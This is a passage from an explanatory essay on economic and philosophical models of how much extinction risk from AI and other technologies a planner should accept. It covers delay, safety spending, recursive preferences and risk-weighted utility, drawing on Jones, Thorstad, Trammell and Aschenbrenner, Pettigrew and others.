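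The disagreement is just as large when the benefit is a longer life for the present generation. Suppose success lets everyone now alive live for 1,400 years instead of 40. Bostrom's 2026 calculation gives a cutoff of 97 percent in this case. Suppose also that later generations would have lived that long anyway, and that humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size. A planner who counts everyone equally should then accept a risk of at most 0.14 percent. The cutoff rises to 12 percent if the planner gives future people one percent of the weight of the living, and to 57 percent if the planner gives them a tenth of a percent.

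Each planner reaches conclusions that many people would reject. The one who counts everyone equally would let eight billion people die of old age rather than accept a 0.2 percent risk of extinction, for the sake of people who might never be born. The other would see nothing wrong with ending humanity painlessly after everyone now alive had died, unless people alive today objected.

A reader in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* complained that Jones ignored digital people and the vast regions of space humanity might settle, and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". That is true if humanity could reach such a future without the gamble. If only the dangerous technology makes that future possible, it is part of the benefit, and including it raises the cutoff.

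### Population growth as the benefit

A blogger explored this possibility directly. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, thought it odd that AI could double lifespans but not change the birth rate, especially if digital minds count as people. The post therefore replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth, n₀ without AI and n₁ with it. For a singularity, the lowest acceptable chance of survival is

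1 − δ* = [(ρ − n₁) / (ρ − n₀)] × (1 − s),

where s is the cutoff that infinite consumption would justify on its own. As n₁ rises towards the discount rate, the required chance of survival falls to zero. Harsimony noted that the formula then permits suicidal risks, and even risks above 100 percent. In fact it stops applying at that point: once the population grows as fast as the planner discounts, welfare is infinite and the cutoff is 100 percent.

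Harsimony put the cutoff at 52 percent if the population grows 1 percent a year without AI and 2 percent with it, compared with about 30 percent in Jones's original model. But the post also describes the required chance of survival at 2 percent growth as basically zero. The two figures fit different discount rates. At γ = 2 and v = 6, lowering ρ from 3 percent to 2 percent raises the formula's cutoff from 54 percent to 100 percent.

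To make the planner more careful, harsimony applied diminishing returns to the number of people as well as to consumption. The reported cutoff is 36 percent when welfare is proportional to the logarithm of the population, and 8 percent in a version where the value of extra people falls faster.

Both versions raise the problem that ū solved for consumption. In the logarithmic version, harsimony set the starting population to 1, reasoning that shifting a utility function makes no difference, but it does once extinction has a fixed value of zero. The logarithm of 1 is also zero, so today's world becomes no better than extinction, and nearly all the value lies in later growth. Doubling the growth rate then justifies a 50 percent risk even without any gain in consumption, more than the 36 percent in the post's summary. With a starting population of eight billion and ρ at 3 percent, doubling it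 justifies only a 1.4 percent risk. Similarly, harsimony found that using today's population in the more cautious version left the required chance of survival at 92 percent whatever the growth rate. Extra people then no longer affect the decision, so the 8 percent cutoff must come almost entirely from consumption.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* attributes to Jones the result that societies with lower discount rates take on more AI risk. A reader of the Substack version asked for an intuitive explanation, since caring about the future would seem to call for caution. Patience makes a planner accept more risk only when the technology permanently increases the number of people or years of life. When the technology raises only consumption and γ is 2 or 3, Jones found that more patient planners accept less risk.

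### Continuing extinction risk and the time of perils

A million-year future is worth a million years only if humanity survives to live through it. Thorstad used this point against a common belief, that a high risk of extinction makes it especially valuable to reduce the risk. In his simplest model, every century is worth v (here the value of one century, and not the value of a year of life) and carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then

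v × (1 − r) / r.

With a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

If people cut this century's risk by a tenth and leave later risks unchanged, the benefit is a tenth of the value of a century, whether the risk started at 20 percent or 2 percent. The cut removes ten times as many percentage points in the more dangerous world, but the future it saves is only a tenth as valuable. If later centuries are worth more than this one, a high risk weakens the case for prevention even more. When the value of a century grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth about 50,000 times the value of this century at a risk of 0.2 percent, but only 4.5 times at a risk of 20 percent.

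Continuing risk similarly affects the cutoff for a new technology. A constant risk of extinction works like a discount rate, even for a planner with no pure time preference. A risk of 20 percent per century equals about 0.22 percent a year. Putting this rate into Jones's formula for infinite consumption at γ = 2 gives a cutoff of 1.4 percent, while a background risk of 0.1 percent per century gives 0.007 percent. When background risk is high, people have less future to lose, so they should accept more risk for a quick gain.

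The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. This hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet able to control that power, and that the risk will drop to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the importance of reducing risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very small. For example, a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend has good reason to spend heavily on protection. If the same daily danger will last all year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

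The table applies the hypothesis to the cutoff for infinite consumption, again with γ = 2, a steady population and no pure time preference.

| Background risk of extinction | δ* for infinite consumption |
|---|---|
| 20 percent a century for ever | 1.4% |
| 20 percent for 20 centuries, then 0.1 percent | 0.4% |
| 20 percent for 10 centuries, then 0.1 percent | 0.06% |
| 20 percent for 2 centuries, then 0.1 percent | 0.01% |
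| 0.1 percent a century for ever | 0.007% |

Thorstad found the arguments for a short time of perils weak. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 a century. Engineered diseases or hostile AI could follow the settlers. Hopes that humanity will become wiser rarely explain how wisdom would lower the risk so far. Even a unified world government, Thorstad calculated, would care about at most 20 times as many people as the largest countries do now, which falls well short of the incentive needed. (Some economic models do predict that rich societies will eventually spend enough on safety to remove most of the danger.)

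The hypothesis can matter even to a planner who thinks it is probably false. If there is a 1 percent chance that the danger will end after two centuries and a 99 percent chance that it never will, the 1.4 percent cutoff drops to 0.6 percent. In an online exchange, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can make risk reduction astronomically valuable on many assumptions. But for a one-in-a-million chance to halve the 1.4 percent cutoff, the later period of safety would have to last about 700 million years.

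Another objection to *High risk, low reward* is that the future could be immensely valuable without being long. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that very advanced technology might create a huge amount of welfare quickly, before humanity died out. This possibility gives more reason to avoid extinction, but also more reason to take the gamble if the same technology carries the risk.

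The same ambiguity affects the time of perils, because AI might end it. Thorstad mentions that a single AI-assisted authority could manage all other threats, but leaves the idea aside as too large a question for his paper. If a successful launch cut the background risk from 20 percent to 0.1 percent a century, and nothing else would, the future would be worth about 1,000 centuries with the technology and 4 without it. A planner who counted all future people equally would then accept up to a 99.6 percent risk of extinction from the launch. If the danger would have ended by itself after two centuries, the cutoff would be 36 percent, the chance that humanity would have died out in those two centuries without the technology.

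## Calculations in which the risk can be delayed or reduced

A risk that is acceptable when the only choice is to launch now or never can still be far too high if people could wait or pay for more safety. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. If the risk is now 4 percent, launching at once has an expected welfare of 0.96 × 341.7, or 328 units, which is 3 more than never launching. But if a year of safety research would halve the risk, waiting a year before launching gives 334.3 units.

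In this model, with no extinction risk, starting the faster growth a year later would lower welfare by only 0.2 percent. The planner should therefore wait if a year of research would reduce the 4 percent risk by as little as 0.12 percentage points. The result is similar at γ = 1, where the cutoff is 36 percent. If the risk is 30 percent, this planner would rather launch now than never, but would wait a year if that lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points. When delay is possible, the decision depends on whether the next reduction in risk outweighs the welfare lost by waiting for it.

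### How long to wait

Waiting has a further cost if the world without the technology is dangerous too. Suppose that a war or an engineered disease might end humanity with probability d each year, and that a successful launch would remove this danger for good. An unsuccessful launch kills everyone. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival should wait as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − δ, grows by a larger proportion each year than d. If research lowers δ at a constant yearly rate k, the time to launch comes when

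δ = d / (d + k).

If the background danger of extinction is 0.1 percent a year and research lowers the technology's risk at a rate of 10 percent a year, the planner waits until that risk falls to 1 percent before launching. The wait is 30 years if the risk starts at 20 percent. Humanity then has a 96 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80 percent if the planner launches immediately. When the only choice is to launch now or never, the same planner would accept any risk short of certainty, because a constant background danger eventually kills everyone if nobody ever launches.

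Bostrom's rule for people now alive has the same form, but it uses ordinary deaths instead of background extinction. People die at a much higher rate than 0.1 percent a year, so with similar progress in safety, they would launch under his formula when the risk fell to 19 percent. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction, and cared only about that, would launch at 9 percent. Those who face the most danger from waiting will therefore want to launch at a much higher risk than a planner for humanity would accept.

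### Growth without the technology, and pauses

In Jones's first model, a society chooses how many years to use AI, and its economy stops growing when it switches AI off. Let the economy instead grow at g₀ = 2 percent a year whenever AI is off, and let the risk arrive year by year. With an effective discount rate r of 2 percent, the planner with γ = 1 now stops when

v(c) + g₀/r = (g − g₀)/h.

When the annual risk h is 1 percent, the right-hand side falls from 10 to 8, because AI adds only 8 percentage points to growth. The left-hand side rises by 1, because extinction would also destroy future ordinary growth. The planner therefore stops when v reaches 7 instead of 10. The planner uses AI for 10 years instead of 40, and the total extinction risk is 9.5 percent instead of 33 percent. At γ = 2, the planner starts only if the annual risk is below about 0.6 percent. The whole change comes from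 ordinary growth, because spreading the risk over time makes no difference by itself.

Suppose that the society can pause before it starts using AI, and that research during the pause lowers the annual risk from AI at a rate of 10 percent a year. At γ = 2, the best plan is to wait just under 30 years, until the annual risk is about 0.05 percent, and then use AI for 18 years, at a total risk of 0.9 percent. At γ = 1, the best plan is to wait 24 years and then use AI for about 800 years, at a total risk of roughly one in two, because each extra year of growth remains attractive however rich people are.

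### Harm that nobody can undo

People may also learn during a delay whether a technology is dangerous. In their 2024 article *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied when to adopt a technology with large benefits and large harms. According to Jones's summary, adopting later can be best if the harms are irreversible.

Because launching AI may be irreversible, it can be worth delaying the launch to test for dangers. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that AI has a fatal flaw, and that a year of testing would reveal it. With γ = 2 and the growth rates used above, launching immediately gives 328 units of welfare. Testing first gives 340.4, because people can abandon the technology if they find the flaw. Even a test with a 3 percent chance of finding the flaw would be worth a year's delay.

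If the harm were reversible, testing would lose its advantage. For example, the flaw might make life worth nothing for one year, after which people would switch the technology off and carry on as before. Launching immediately would then give 340.8 units, slightly more than testing first, because people would discover the flaw just as well by using the technology as by testing it.

All these rules assume that one decision-maker controls the launch date. A country that expects a rival to launch anyway gains little safety by holding back. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard theory predicts delay when an investment's outcome is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a game in which each side tries to move first.

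### How much to spend on safety

People can also buy safety directly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones took the development of AI as given and asked what share of its income a society should spend on making it safer. If s is that share, the best amount satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life).

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, which is about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so the society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

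In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. In the baseline, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The planner has γ = 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

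| Change from Jones's baseline | Share of GDP spent each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, the planner should spend nothing if the risk is only 0.1 percent and the other inputs stay at their baseline values.

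The curvature parameter γ has little effect on this choice, because the choice doesn't involve the enormous gains in consumption that made the yes-or-no cutoffs vary so much. With the value of life held at 180 years of consumption, Jones's equation gives 18.0 percent of GDP at γ = 1, 15.8 percent at γ = 2 and 14.2 percent at γ = 3. Whether to spend anything doesn't depend on γ, because the first dollar comes out of today's consumption, and all the utility functions have the same slope at that level. A higher γ only increases the utility lost from large cuts in consumption.

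### A problem with the baseline

The baseline figure looks too high given Jones's own value of life, $10 million. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person if income equals consumption, as in the model. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The society would be paying roughly $27 million for each life it expected to save. Airbags, which Platypus Economics uses to introduce Jones's argument, save lives at about $1.2 million each.

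The discrepancy seems to come from the units of time. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the sacrifice of consumption only once per ten-year period. Counting the sacrifice in all ten years has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten.

| Extinction risk over the decade | Share of GDP, as Jones calculates it | Share of GDP if all ten years of sacrifice count |
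|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the arithmetic corrected, spending is worthwhile at Jones's baseline effectiveness only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Most of his simulations would also give an optimal spending of zero. The case for heavy spending still holds for anyone who puts the risk at 5 or 10 percent, or who thinks safety research is much more effective than he assumed.

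A simpler calculation in the same paper does not have this problem. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is more than 5 percent of GDP a year. But this is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, and Jones noted that the justified amount depends on how much risk the money removes.

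### What a planner would give up to remove the risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also calculated the value of removing the risk entirely. They assumed that a safe AI takeover would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and they discounted the future at 3 percent. At γ = 1, a planner facing a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to make the takeover safe. If the risk were instead a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance 50 years later, the planner would give up 25 percent.

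The first of these figures follows from the assumed growth, though it sounds absurd. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, people who consume an eighth of what they could are only seven years behind where they would otherwise be. They would be very poor at first but soon far richer than anyone is now. The planner accepts the early poverty because the later riches are worth so much when γ = 1.

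Growiec and Prettner conclude that there is a "colossal" underinvestment in AI safety. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, which is tiny compared with 25 percent of consumption, let alone 87.5 percent. But those percentages measure the value of guaranteed safety, not how much safety the next billion dollars would buy. Without an estimate of effectiveness, such as the η in Jones's equation, a government cannot use them to decide how much to spend.

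Growiec and Prettner also calculated yes-or-no cutoffs, which are far lower than Jones's for γ above 1. In their preferred case, with γ = 1.5, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. Most of the difference comes from the value they assign to life. They set the utility of death equal to that of a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The next table shows the value of a year of life that this implies, and the cutoffs that would result from using Jones's value of 6 instead.

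| γ | Cutoff in *The Economics of p(doom)* | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At γ = 2, one year of an average American's life would be worth about $2.6 billion. No evidence on what people pay for safety supports a figure close to that. The very low cutoffs therefore depend on both curvature and treating extinction as an extreme fall in consumption. The payment at γ = 1 is much less sensitive. With a value of 6, the planner would still give up 80 percent of consumption to remove the 10 percent risk.

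A delay makes even certain extinction less bad for a planner who discounts the future. Growiec and Prettner found that, with γ = 1.5, the planner would accept a takeover that was sure to cause extinction if the extinction came at least 196 years later. With a value of life of 6, the minimum delay falls to 63 years.

### Why richer societies may buy more safety

So far, the amount that people will pay for safety has been based on today's incomes, but v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption, rises as people get richer. At γ = 2, doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13, so the money value of a year of life rises more than fourfold. Safety is then a luxury good, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on it. At γ = 1, the money value of a year rises only 2.2 times.

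Robert Hall and Jones used this reasoning in their 2007 article *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* to explain why medicine takes up a growing share of national income. Jones extended it to dangerous technologies in his 2016 article *Life and Growth*, where he found that a rich enough society may do best to slow or even stop their development.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, asked whether this effect could be strong enough to let humanity survive indefinitely. In their model, technology A grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of that amount and give up the rest for safety. The annual extinction risk is

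h = h̄ × A^α × x^β,

where h̄ is a constant. In the main simulation α = 1 and β = 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that kept its consumption fixed while technology doubled would have to halve x, and its risk would therefore fall by half.

While people are poor, the planner sets x to 1 and spends nothing on safety, so the risk rises with technology. At some level of wealth it becomes worth giving up consumption, and from then on x falls. The best choice of x balances two effects. One percent more consumption adds utility in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. It also raises the extinction risk by β percent, at a cost of β × h × the value of humanity's future. The planner keeps the two equal:

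C^(1−γ) = β × h × (value of the future).

If γ is above 1, the left-hand side shrinks towards zero as people get richer. Utility has an upper limit, so the value of the future approaches a limit too, and h must also shrink towards zero. Each year h falls by a roughly constant percentage, which is fast enough to keep the total risk over all future time finite. Humanity therefore has a positive probability of surviving for ever. This holds at any positive discount rate.

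At γ = 1, the value of the future keeps growing, and the annual risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years. Extinction is still certain eventually, because the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the annual risk settles at a constant level, and extinction is again certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that long-run survival is possible under the best policy if and only if γ is above 1.

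In their simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's annual risk is about 0.1 percent. The risk rises for about 25 more years and then falls, eventually by 0.4 percent a year. From today, the probability that humanity never destroys itself is about 65 percent. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, and the share of potential consumption that people give up for safety approaches 100 percent. People still get richer because potential consumption grows faster than the share they keep shrinks.

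This is an economic reason to expect a time of perils. It also means that growth helps protect humanity. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of survival by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten dangerous years. Permanent stagnation would make extinction certain, because any constant annual risk eventually kills everyone.

Besides depending on γ, survival requires β to be larger than α, so that safety measures can outpace the dangers of new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this, noting that otherwise humanity could survive only by reducing its consumption to nothing. Growth also has to stay fast enough. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, that power would have to exceed 5 with the values in the simulation.

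Growth most clearly reduces risk when the danger comes from having a technology, as with nuclear arsenals. In Jones's models, the danger comes from developing and deploying AI, and each step carries the same risk whether people take it slowly or quickly. Faster progress then doesn't change the total risk, and stopping altogether is safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that safety policy can make faster progress safer in this case too, but only under particular assumptions about how the risks of simultaneous projects combine.

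Their planner also chooses the best policy at every moment. If safety measures instead improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of technological progress, faster growth could reduce a positive chance of survival to zero. Actual governments may fall well short of the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on reducing existential risk, even if they discount the future at ordinary rates.

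## Theories that separate risk aversion from diminishing returns

Nearly every cutoff so far depends on γ, which determines four things at once. If γ = 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to a woman once her consumption has doubled. If she expects it to double over the next 35 years, she will save a dollar only if it grows to at least four, even if she isn't impatient. A planner with the same γ would take a dollar from her to give to someone with half her consumption, as long as more than 25 cents reached that person. And she would risk losing at most a third of her current consumption for an even chance of doubling it.

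There is no obvious reason why one number should fit the facts about diminishing returns, saving, inequality and risk. Someone might be content with an income that rises and falls from year to year and still refuse to gamble with her life. Several theories therefore use a separate parameter for the attitude to risk, though not all of them make the planner more cautious about extinction.

### Epstein–Zin preferences

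The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed the best-known separation in 1989. It works in two steps. Let V be a person's welfare from now on, in units of yearly consumption. She first replaces her uncertain future with M, the certain level of welfare that she would find equally good:

M = (E[V_next^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

She then combines M with what she consumes today:

V = [(1 − β) × c^(1−σ) + β × M^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)),

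where β is the weight on the future. Economists call these preferences recursive, because welfare today depends on welfare tomorrow, which depends on the day after. Here γ describes only risk, and σ (sigma) describes only how much she dislikes consumption that varies over time. Her willingness to shift consumption between years is 1/σ. In the CRRA family it has to be 1/γ, a difference that de Groot, Richter and Throckmorton point out.

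One side effect is that people care about when they learn their fate, even if they can't change it. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) complained that economists rarely check how much their chosen parameters imply people would pay for early news. A planner with these preferences might pay to find out whether a technology would be fatal, even if nobody could stop it.

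Cordoba and Ripoll's *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017) applies recursive preferences to health and longevity. Their earlier paper, *Beyond expected utility in the economics of health and longevity* (2013), had raised the problem of the zero points, in which the standard model can assign a negative value to poor people's lives. Their remedy is to set both the willingness to shift consumption over time and the coefficient of risk aversion below one (σ > 1 and γ < 1).

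If the welfare of death is zero and γ is below 1, a risk δ of immediate death multiplies welfare by (1 − δ)^(1/(1−γ)). At γ = 5/6 the exponent is 6, so a 1 percent risk of death is about as bad as permanently losing 6 percent of consumption. This matches Jones's v = 6, but here the value holds at every income and no living person is better off dead, even without the constant ū.

The same change makes a planner willing to accept a much higher risk of extinction. The table shows the earlier choice between 2 and 10 percent growth, with an effective discount rate of 2 percent and γ chosen so that v = 6 when consumption is constant.

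| Strength of diminishing returns | δ*, standard model | δ*, recursive preferences with γ = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 10% |

For infinite consumption, the cutoff in the last column would be 100 percent in every row. A σ of 2 or 3 still makes a planner reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later, but welfare no longer has an upper limit, because that limit came from using the same number for risk. Anyone who defends Jones's lower cutoffs on the ground that people strongly prefer steady consumption is therefore using evidence about saving to draw a conclusion about attitudes toward risk.

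### Risk aversion about total welfare

A planner might be risk-averse about the total welfare of history rather than about consumption. Jones's planner is risk-neutral about total welfare, so if she gives all years equal weight, she is indifferent between a certain 500 years of good life for humanity and an even chance of 1,000 years or none.

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, studied a planner who would take the certain 500 years. They considered a collapse of civilisation that pollution makes more likely. If W is the sum of utility up to the collapse, their planner maximises the expected value of

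(1 − e^(−εW)) / ε,

where ε (epsilon) measures aversion to risk over total welfare. The expression can't exceed 1/ε, so an early end is a disaster while a few extra centuries at the end of a long history add little. They considered Epstein–Zin preferences and decided against them, because such preferences can lead a person to reject an option that turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Their risk-averse planner has no pure time preference, but she still discounts the future because later generations may never exist and she wants to secure some welfare first. With constant utility u and an annual extinction risk h, her expected welfare is u/(h + εu), compared with u/(h + ρ) for an ordinary planner with time preference ρ. If εu equals ρ, both planners discount at the same rate, and nobody could tell them apart by how much they save. But the risk-averse planner would pay 1 + ρ/h times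 as much to reduce the extinction risk, or 16 times as much if ρ is 1.5 percent and h is 0.1 percent.

The cutoff for a technology that permanently raises utility also falls by a factor of 16. At γ = 2, if consumption would otherwise stay constant, the ordinary planner accepts up to a 14.3 percent risk in exchange for infinite consumption, while the risk-averse planner accepts up to 0.9 percent (14.3/16). At γ = 1, the ordinary planner accepts any risk short of certainty, but the risk-averse planner accepts at most 6.25 percent, because her welfare without the technology is already 375 out of a maximum of 400.

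Bommier and colleagues tested the idea on climate policy, assuming a time preference of 1.5 percent and a collapse that leaves people living on about $1,000 a year. In their milder scenario, tripling the pre-industrial amount of greenhouse gas brings a 0.01 percent annual risk of collapse. The ordinary planner never adopts cleaner technology, while the risk-averse planner adopts it after about 15 years and keeps the gas below double its pre-industrial level. The risk had to be a hundred times higher before the ordinary planner behaved in roughly the same way.

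Most of the gap arose because the ordinary planner discounted the distant future simply for being distant, rather than from risk aversion. When Bommier and colleagues lowered time preference to 0.1 percent and refitted both planners, the two chose almost the same policy, mainly because the ordinary planner's choice changed. The factor of 1 + ρ/h leads to the same conclusion, since it falls to 1 as ρ falls to zero. Bommier and colleagues did not claim that either planner was the right one.

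### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In the theories above that use expected utility, the weight of an outcome is its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak, building on work by the economist John Quiggin, argues that a rational person may also care where an outcome ranks among the possibilities. Her theory has the name risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, a person starts from the worse one and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability p:

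u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of improvement counts as only a quarter.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species as much as the last. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under expected utility theory she should choose the second reserve, since its expected value is 50. With r(p) = p², the second reserve is worth only 25, so she should choose the first. Diminishing returns cannot explain this choice, because each new species is worth the same to her. A reader of *Longtermism risk and extinction*, an online post presenting the argument, objected that regret could explain it, because seeing no birds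 is worse if she knows she could have seen 49.

Better-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. People typically prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also typically prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Mogensen (2022) explains in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no assignment of utilities to these sums permits both choices under expected utility. With r(p) = p², both choices make sense if the person values $5 million between about 1.2 and 3 times as much as $1 million.

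For the extinction gamble, the planner now accepts the technology if r(1 − δ) × U(with) is at least U(without). If r squares the chance of success, the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − √[U(without) / U(with)].

For a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent, the ratio is 350/550 at γ = 1, and the cutoff falls from 36 to 20 percent. At γ = 2, it falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. An ordinary planner who took the square root of total welfare before averaging would get the same figures here, although the two theories differ on what the caution is for.

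Buchak suggests that caring about the worse half of the outcomes five times as much as the better half is near the limit of what is reasonable. If r is a power of p, this limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6.

| γ | δ*, expected utility | δ*, chance squared | δ*, near Buchak's limit | δ*, chance squared and value of life refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 20% | 16% | 29% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
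| 3 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The last column corrects for a kind of double counting. Jones derived v = 6 from what people pay to avoid small risks, assuming that they weigh probabilities in proportion. If they square their chance of survival instead, they treat a 1-in-10,000 risk of death like a 2-in-10,000 risk, and the same payment implies that a year of life is worth only three years' consumption. This correction removes most of the extra caution at γ = 2 and 3. The lower figures therefore suit a planner who thinks humanity's survival calls for more caution than people show with their own lives, but not one who only wants to respect how people already feel about risk.

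A planner with γ = 1 still accepts any risk for infinite consumption, even if we square the chance of success or take the square root of welfare. At a risk of 99 percent, the 1 percent chance of success counts as 1 in 10,000, so success has to be worth 10,000 times today's utility instead of 100 times. The utility of infinite consumption exceeds any such finite amount. A ceiling on total welfare limited the planner of Bommier and colleagues, and a square root has no such ceiling.

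### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Risk aversion lowers the cutoff because extinction is the worst outcome in these examples, but some futures might be worse. The philosopher Pettigrew considered a total utilitarian who adds up all human pleasure, subtracts all human pain and then applies Buchak's theory with an exponent of 1.5. This is a moderate exponent, with which Sheila would value an even chance of 100 birds at about 35. The table gives his values, in years of extremely happy life, and the weights that follow from them.

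| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, but the miserable one gets nearly five times as much weight. The expected value is about +10¹⁴, but the risk-weighted value is about −10¹². This planner would rather fund a charity that slightly raises the chance of painless extinction than one that lowers it.

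Pettigrew then argued that even people who don't mind risk should choose this way. He imagined a mountaineer leading a roped party of eight that she cannot consult. Five would climb on and three would turn back. He thought she should turn back, because choices that may harm others should give extra weight to the cautious among them. Most people are fairly cautious, and future people probably will be too. He did not say that anyone should act on the conclusion. He expected many readers to take it as proof that something is wrong with adding up pleasure and pain in this way, and he left that question open.

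The result is fragile and holds only if the exponent is above about 1.4. Pettigrew found that it reverses even at 1.5 if art, knowledge and other goods make the happy future two or three times as valuable as its pleasure alone, or if the charity that prevents extinction is also fairly good at improving the future. The result also depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If the chances of the happy and miserable futures rise to 10 percent and 0.1 percent, still a ratio of a hundred to one, their weights become 3.2 and 0.15 percent, and the same risk-averse planner wants humanity to survive.

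Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute each step. They think the mountaineer should turn back because nobody agreed to a serious risk of injury, and that this explanation is simpler than a duty to adopt cautious people's attitudes. They also point out that our choices affect who will live and how those people will feel about risk. A couple might have a child in their twenties, when their life is unstable, or a different child in their thirties, when it is stable. The first child would face a gamble and grow up hating gambles, while the second would have a safe life and grow up despising safety. If the couple defer to the attitude of whichever child they have, they will conclude that they should have had the other.

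Their practical reply seems the most damaging. At any level of risk aversion, it is better to reduce the chance of permanent tyranny or other lasting misery directly than to reduce it by the same amount by ending humanity. Real attempts to end humanity would also involve means such as war or disease, and could easily leave survivors in the miserable future the planner most wanted to avoid.

They raised a difficulty for Buchak's theory as well. Suppose that civilisations on two planets will both become utopias, worth 100 each, with probability 70 percent, or otherwise both become dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worse than extinction. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has a 50 percent chance of working and would let it end both civilisations. If the technology fails, humanity ends only itself. Waiting has a value of −15.5, which is worse than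 the −2 for ending itself now, even though waiting might remove a gamble on the other planet that the planner considers unacceptable. Waiting is worse because it adds a middling outcome, the end of both civilisations, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

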